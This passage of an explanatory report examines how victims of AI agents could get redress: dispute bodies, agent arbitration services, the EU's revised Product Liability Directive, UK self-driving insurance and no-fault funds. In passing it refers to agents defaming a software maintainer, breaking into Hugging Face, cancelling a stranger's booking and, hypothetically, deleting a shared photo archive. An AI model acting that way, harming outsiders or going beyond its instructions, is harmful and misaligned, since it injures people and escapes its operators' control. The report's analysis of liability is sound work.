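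A DSA body suits her better if the article is on a platform the body covers. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't judge whether content is illegal, so she would have to argue that the article broke the platform's rules on harassment. The centre decided against the platform in only 29 of 79 cases about posts reported for harassment. ADR Point, a Greek body that works in French and covers illegal speech, could consider whether the article is defamatory, but it would struggle to establish whether she had faked the tests.

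If ADR Point decided in her favour, the platform might remove the article within weeks, before she could get a court to identify the operator. If the platform refused, she would be no better off. She couldn't get compensation in either case. If the operator had published the article on his own website, there would be no platform to complain about.

The operator could also contest the removal before a different body. A platform may refuse to take part in a dispute if a body has already resolved one about the same content on the same grounds, which should protect her from having to win twice. But the platform would decide whether to use that right.

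Agents could also flood these bodies with complaints. A platform usually pays a fee even when it wins, so an operator could drive up the platform's costs by filing thousands of automated disputes. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, although it attributes the March record to user groups. A small refundable deposit would discourage mass filing, but it would also burden people with only one complaint. UDRP panels have already received careless AI-written submissions, and one warned in 2025 that AI-generated responses "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless someone has checked them thoroughly.

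### An agent's mistaken order

None of the three designs deals well with the twelve lamps that an agent ordered instead of one.

| Design | What the buyer could do | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| UDRP | Nothing | Nothing |
| DSA dispute bodies | Nothing | Contest a marketplace's decision to suspend its account or remove its listing |
| EU shopping platform, now closed | Complain, and probably get no reply | In most countries, nothing |

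Consumer schemes are for buyers, so the shop cannot use them. Under the new directive, the buyer could ask a dispute body to contact a shop in the EU. The shop would have to reply but could decline to take part.

A marketplace could do better by copying the UDRP. It would require every user who connects an agent to accept the decisions of an independent panel. It would also hold the payment for a few days and limit the panel to deciding whether the order matched the user's instruction. A panelist could decide this by comparing the order with the original instruction, if the agent's provider had kept it. If they didn't match, the shop would take the lamps back and the provider would pay the shop's costs.

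For harm outside a marketplace, the closest equivalent to a registrar would be the registry that issues agent IDs. It could require operators to accept small claims from outsiders, such as the tennis player who lost her court, and suspend the ID of anyone who ignored a decision. Suspension wouldn't repay her for the court, so the registry would also need a deposit from each operator.

### Arbitration services built for agents

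Several companies already offer to settle disputes between agents. ArbitrateX promises on its website a binding AI ruling in under 60 seconds for a 2 per cent fee, or 25 cents in its example of a $12.50 dispute. No traditional court or arbitrator could hear a claim that small. Abba Baba (2026) describes a similar service for agents that trade on its marketplace, where neither side has a human to contact.

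The GenLayer Foundation and 26 companies launched Internet Court, the most ambitious project, on 10 July. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes it as an open standard that lets two agents make a deal, hold the payment in escrow and settle a disagreement in one system. Circle, the issuer of USDC, plans a similar system with both AI and human arbitrators, but its chief executive did not describe it as live, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). Resolution.inc (2026) announced a service on 4 December that relies on mediation and mutual agreement, so either side can walk away.

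No ruling from any of these services appears to be public. The claims about their speed and price come from the companies themselves, and nobody can yet check whether the decisions are fair or whether a court would enforce one made entirely by software. The long-established American Arbitration Association has been more cautious. Its AI arbitrator handles only construction disputes of up to $25,000 argued on paper, according to Law360's *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends*, and in late 2025 it was drafting awards and recommendations rather than running agent cases.

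Holding the money in escrow solves the enforcement problem the same way the registrar's lock does, but deciding who is right is harder. Stone (2026) points out in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for agent disputes, that a valid cryptographic record of a transaction doesn't prove that anyone fulfilled the contract. For example, the record can show that a seller's agent delivered a file even if the file is useless.

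Arbitration also depends on consent, and an agent may accept an arbitration clause that its user never sees. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a standard that records the terms an agent accepted and stops it from making riskier choices until a person approves. This helps the user and the other side of the deal, but the maintainer in Lyon and the tennis player have accepted no terms and have no money in escrow. They could start a case only if a service made its members agree in advance to answer complaints from outsiders, as ICANN does with everyone who registers a .com address.

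## Compensation without proof of fault: product liability and motor insurance

Neither the maintainer in Lyon nor the tennis player could easily show that somebody had been careless. People hurt by faulty goods or cars have long had the same problem. Lawmakers responded with strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and with funds that pay when there is nobody to sue. The European Union applies strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. Britain requires insurers to pay victims of self-driving cars before anyone settles who was to blame, and a fund run by British insurers compensates people injured by untraced drivers.

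### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. The new directive treats it as one, whether it runs on the customer's laptop or in the cloud, and counts a company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares the software seller's new position with that of a kettle maker.

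The old law still governs products already on sale, but a substantial modification turns the modified version into a new product from the day of the change. The recitals, the explanatory notes that open the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), extend this to software updates and to an AI system's continued learning. Agents change often, so one on sale since 2025 will probably come under the new rules after its first big upgrade, though not after a small bug fix.

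A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not just the buyer. It also considers how people could foreseeably use the product and whether the product can keep learning. Anyone who suffers harm can claim, including a bystander.

According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should stay liable for the harm it causes. Some members of the Singapore working group argued much the same about agents. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will try this defence when an agent behaves unexpectedly. By the Singapore members' reasoning, it should usually fail, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.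 Finland excludes the defence entirely, while Germany keeps it for most products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### A deleted photo archive

Suppose a man in Hamburg buys a new agent early in 2027 and tells it to remove the duplicate pictures from a folder he shares with his sister. The agent deletes her entire archive. She has no other copy, and a data recovery firm charges her €600 to restore it.

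She sues the developer. She has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The recovery bill proves the damage, and the directive lets the court presume much of what she must show about the defect and the causal link.

| What she shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence the court ordered | The defect |
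| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect |
| The agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The defect |
| The agent was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she can't prove, or both |

If an agent wipes someone's archive while looking for duplicates, that is probably an obvious malfunction. If the developer disputes this, Article 9 lets the archive's owner ask the court to order disclosure of the developer's evidence. She needs to present only enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to compile new documents. The second row of the table would help her if EU law required the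 agent to keep logs and it kept none. The last row suits AI claims particularly well, since she wouldn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes proof hard.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can't rely on an exclusion in its terms of service, and it can't reduce what it owes by blaming her brother's instruction, because a third party's contribution doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability to the victim. It might argue that she was partly at fault for keeping no backup. If that fails, she gets the €600. Under the old rules, the loss of her data would not have counted, and Januschewsky notes that victims also had to bear the first €500 of property damage.

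A lawyer could easily cost more than €600, so a claim like hers makes most sense as part of a group. The directive allows somebody to sue on behalf of many victims. If the same fault had wiped 5,000 archives, the joint claim would be worth €3 million.

Article 9 obliges only the parties to the lawsuit to hand over evidence, and national law decides what she can get from anyone else. If her brother had run the agent on his own machine, he might hold the logs, and she would be suing the developer without them.

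### Who has to pay

If the company that sold the agent built it on another company's model, and a defect in the model made the agent defective, the sister can sue either company for the full amount. The companies then settle their shares between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe.

A distributor that can't tell a victim within a month who made or supplied the product becomes liable itself. The same applies to an online marketplace that made the product look like its own. The law rarely requires a company to give a victim this information. The victim then has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, which company is responsible. By contrast, the deadline for Shambaugh's defamation claim runs from publication, even if he never finds the operator.

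The operator is not on the list of liable parties unless it built the agent or substantially modified it. Januschewsky thinks that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, which must be right. But the directive's definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the first commercial use of such a product in the EU counts as putting it into service. A retailer that wrote its own purchasing agent could therefore be strictly liable to an outsider whom the agent harmed. Januschewsky, who writes software tools and uses them privately at work, assumes that this does not place them on the market. Courts may have to decide whether that is enough to avoid liability.

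Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers developed or supplied it outside a business. OpenClaw, the free software behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh, might be exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

### The harms on the list

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Victims of such harm can recover the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost after an injury. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough for a claim by themselves.

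| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to Shambaugh's reputation | No | Reputation is not on the list |
| Hugging Face's clean-up after the break-in | No | Only human beings can claim |
| The tennis player's lost booking | No | Purely economic loss |
| The lamp shop's unwanted order | No | A company's economic loss |
| Personal data exposed by a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal | No | A leak doesn't destroy or corrupt the data |
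| The sister's photo archive | Yes | Private data destroyed |
| An illness that worsens after an agent moves a medical appointment | Yes | Personal injury |

The rules on work use are stricter for data than for physical property. A laptop used both at home and for work is covered, but data used even partly for work are not. If the sister sold a few of her pictures each year, she could lose the claim for those pictures, and perhaps for the rest of the archive. According to the recitals, lawmakers excluded such data because they feared too many lawsuits.

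Most of the victims in earlier cases failed because they could not get evidence from the developer. Article 9 of the directive solves this problem, but mainly for claims over injuries, damaged property and lost files. Agents that work online more often cause strangers financial loss, invade their privacy or damage their reputation. The directive leaves other national claims intact, so those victims can still sue in negligence or defamation, but they cannot use Article 9 to get evidence.

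The directive, like American product liability law, is hard to apply to unreleased models such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Testing a model inside the EU might count as putting a product into service, but testing it in America would not.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no public progress.

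Germany has since caught up. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that day. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989 and expects the first court rulings to show when a software fault justifies compensation. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Sweden will also miss the deadline, since the law a parliamentary committee endorsed in November would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*).

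If a country is late in implementing a directive, a victim there can't normally enforce it against a private company. The courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but hardly anyone would do so over €600 of lost photos.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have suited more of the victims in the table. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a causal link between a defendant's carelessness and what the AI did. Companies could have used the directive, and it would have covered any harm that national law recognised. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

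*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would include a case like Hugging Face's. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives regulators no power to award compensation. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several MEPs see the recent incidents as evidence of gaps in the law.

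### The insurer pays first

In a product liability claim, the victim still has to pursue the manufacturer. The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* passes that task to an insurer. Section 2 makes the insurer of a self-driving vehicle liable for death, injury or property damage that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and the victim doesn't need to prove a defect or carelessness. Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) describes this as the "single insurer" approach, because the same insurer also pays the person in the driving seat.

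A car that is driving itself knocks a woman off her bicycle. Her losses come to £20,000: £15,000 for her injuries, £4,000 in lost earnings and £1,000 for the bicycle. A court would put a quarter of the blame on her because she was looking at her phone, so the car's insurer owes her £15,000.

After settling with the cyclist, the insurer can claim against anyone who would have been liable to her under ordinary law, such as the carmaker or the software company. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that this includes liability under existing product liability law. Leaving aside legal costs, whether the insurer's claim succeeds makes no difference to the cyclist.

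| What the insurer achieves | Cyclist receives | Carmaker pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves that a defect caused the crash | £15,000 | £15,000 | Nothing |
| Settles for 60 per cent | £15,000 | £9,000 | £6,000 |
| Can't prove anything | £15,000 | Nothing | £15,000 |

The insurer is much better suited to this argument than the cyclist, because it has lawyers and engineers and may have twenty similar crashes to compare. It also can't use its customer's failings against her. If the owner didn't install an update that he knew was critical to safety, the insurer must still pay the cyclist and can then try to recover the money from him. The owner may also lose cover for his own injuries.

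The Act also covers physical damage to a company's property, such as a shop's broken window, up to a limit that is currently £1.2 million per accident. It does not cover a shop that only loses customers because the crash closed the road.

There appears to be no reported court decision under section 2, although it has been in force since April 2021. It applies only to vehicles on a government list, which was empty for years. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* still described fully automated vehicles as a future development, with self-driving modes for motorways, traffic jams and parking expected first. A 2024 Act will replace the list with a system of authorisation, which the government has planned to complete in 2027. Until there are claims, nobody knows how often insurers will recover payouts from carmakers, and so how much of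 the cost motorists will bear.

An equivalent rule for agents would help the tennis player much as a refund rule would, except that the agent's insurer would pay her. She would only have to show that an agent had cancelled her booking without a person approving it. But the rule would have to cover financial loss, which the 2018 Act does not, and she would need a way to find the insurer, as a road accident victim can by looking up the number plate.

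### The fund for untraced drivers

In Britain, a hit-and-run victim who cannot identify the driver can turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which insurers set up in 1946 under an agreement with the government. Every insurer that sells compulsory motor cover must belong to the MIB and pay a levy. One agreement covers people hurt by uninsured drivers, and another, whose current version dates from 2017, covers people hurt by untraced drivers.

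MIB has said that an uninsured or hit-and-run driver injures someone every 20 minutes, or about 26,000 people a year. The levy, which pays for everything from a sprained wrist to lifelong care, has been about £400 million a year in recent years. That is roughly £10 for each of some 40 million licensed vehicles, although an older estimate of £30 a policy still circulates.

The victim doesn't have to name anyone, but compensation again depends on carelessness. MIB pays only if it concludes that the untraced driver would probably have been liable, so a pedestrian who stepped out in front of a careful driver gets nothing. In this respect, the victim's claim is harder than it would be under the 2018 Act. However, MIB does most of the investigating, and the victim can appeal to an independent arbitrator.

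The exclusions mostly target claims that are hard to check or that somebody else should pay.

- MIB won't pay for damage to property by an unidentified vehicle unless the accident also seriously injured somebody, which in general means two nights in hospital or three outpatient sessions.
- It won't reimburse another insurer that has already paid the victim.
- It won't compensate a passenger who knew that the vehicle was stolen or uninsured.

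A hit-and-run is easy to invent because no other driver can contradict the story. MIB can ask for a signed statement, medical records and any police report, and it can compare the claim with the industry's databases of insured vehicles and past claims. It also works closely with the Insurance Fraud Bureau, which looks for organised scams. The injury rule probably prevents more fraud than any of these measures, since a fraudster claiming for vehicle damage would first need to spend two nights in hospital.

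A fund for agents would lack that safeguard. Someone could have an anonymous agent cancel his own holiday booking, then claim the cost with a genuine log as evidence. He could also have another agent file that claim and a thousand more under other names. The fund would need to check identities, compare claims, and probably refuse small losses such as the tennis player's.

### What motor insurance has that agents lack

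Both British schemes depend on arrangements that motorists take for granted.

| | Motor vehicles | Online agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory policy | Driving without one is a crime, and police cameras help to enforce this | No general duty to insure |
| Register | Number plates, and a database linking them to insurers | None that a victim can search |
| Measurable risk | Decades of claims, by vehicle, driver and postcode | Few claims, and no agreed way to count agents |
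| Levy base | Every motor insurer | Nobody yet |

Compulsory insurance would work best if the duty fell on the companies that host agents, since there are few of them and regulators can find them. Requiring every user to buy cover would be impractical. Someone who runs an open model at home could evade the duty, as uninsured drivers do, unless banks and booking sites refused agents without a valid ID linked to insurance. Those IDs would also provide a register of insured agents.

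Pricing the risk is the harder problem. Insurers price a car by the year and the driver, but seventeen copies of one AI agent might do as much damage as one copy or seventeen times as much, depending on what they can access. Charging by transaction might work better than charging by agent, at least for agents that buy things. An insurer could charge a fraction of a penny per purchase, and more for agents with permission to delete files.

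The levy could be charged on paid subscriptions. If 10 million subscribers each paid £2 a year, the fund would collect £20 million. If each claim cost an average of £500 to investigate and pay, that would cover 40,000 claims a year. Subscribers would be paying for harm caused by anonymous operators who contribute nothing, and many would resent it, but careful motorists have paid for hit-and-run drivers in the same way since 1946.

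### Proposals for compulsory cover and no-fault funds

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, a 2019 expert report for the European Commission, recommended compulsory insurance for some technologies and a compensation fund for victims of unidentified or uninsured ones. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other serious harm. Parliament opposed using public money for a fund. The Commission's 2022 proposals included neither strict liability for operators nor compulsory insurance.

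Article 8(5) of the new Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to compensate victims from a fund, "preferably not funded by public revenue", where nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. A country could use this to create a body like the UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) for defective agents, but only for damage that the directive covers. Countries remain free to set up wider schemes outside the directive, and some already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective.

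American proposals focus on disasters. Cristian Trout argued in a 2024 paper that developers of the most advanced models should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophic losses and have to insure against them, as nuclear power companies do. In the American nuclear scheme, each reactor's operator carries private insurance, and all operators must contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that coverage. This gives every company a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but a similar scheme for AI would not cover small losses, such as a cancelled booking.

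The closest American model for compensating everyday harm caused by AI agents is the federal vaccine injury programme. It charges 75 cents for each disease a vaccine dose protects against and pays people who suffer recognised injuries, without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault. A published table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear. A fund for such harm could start with a similar table of easily verified harms, such as a cancelled booking or a wrongly placed order, and pay a fixed sum for each.

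### Insurers and agents in 2026

Many insurers are removing AI cover from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought American regulators' permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion at the time.

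Others sell AI cover as a separate product. Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy in 2025 that pays a company's damages and legal costs when its AI tool performs worse than it did when the cover began. It wouldn't pay out if an agent made only its usual number of mistakes, however much those mistakes cost a third party. The start-up AIUC tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover based on the results. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured AI performance since 2018.

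All these policies are voluntary, and they protect the company that buys them. An injured third party must first establish that the operator is liable, and the insurance then gives the operator money to pay her. If a two-person business runs an agent under a general policy that excludes AI, she may win her case and collect nothing. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for such exclusions before the new EU rules apply.

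Insurers worry most that many agents will fail together. Car crashes are mostly independent of each other, so an insurer can predict next year's total. One bad update, however, could affect every copy of an agent at once, a risk that also worries the banks that handle chargebacks. A broker at Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not one agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. This risk is a good reason to cap each policy or have the state back the largest losses, but a weaker reason to refuse to insure small, ordinary errors. It also limits what compulsory insurance can do, because requiring cover that insurers won't sell amounts to banning the agents.

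### Whether funds make people careless

People have less reason to be careful if a fund pays for the damage they cause, and there is some evidence of this from motor insurance. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurers and lose part of their right to sue, raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. They found that wider insurance also increased deaths. In 2001, however, David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no clear effect of no-fault laws on accidents.

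Defenders of insurance reply that the insurer can discourage carelessness instead, by recovering money from whoever caused the harm and charging risky customers more. The American studies don't settle whether this works, because no-fault laws restrict lawsuits against the careless driver, whereas Britain's 2018 Act preserves them and lets the insurer bring them. An insurer that has paid for three hundred cancelled bookings has a much stronger reason to sue the developer than any one person who lost a booking.

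The reply works for agents that somebody has insured. An insurer could charge less for an agent that asks permission before it spends money or deletes anything, and make the operator pay the first part of each loss. AIUC's combination of testing and insurance is an early attempt at this. The reply is much weaker for a fund like MIB, whose levy doesn't depend on how carefully any particular motorist drives. A hit-and-run driver pays nothing unless someone finds him, so a fund for anonymous agents should spend part of its levy on tracing their operators and keep the right to recover from those it finds.
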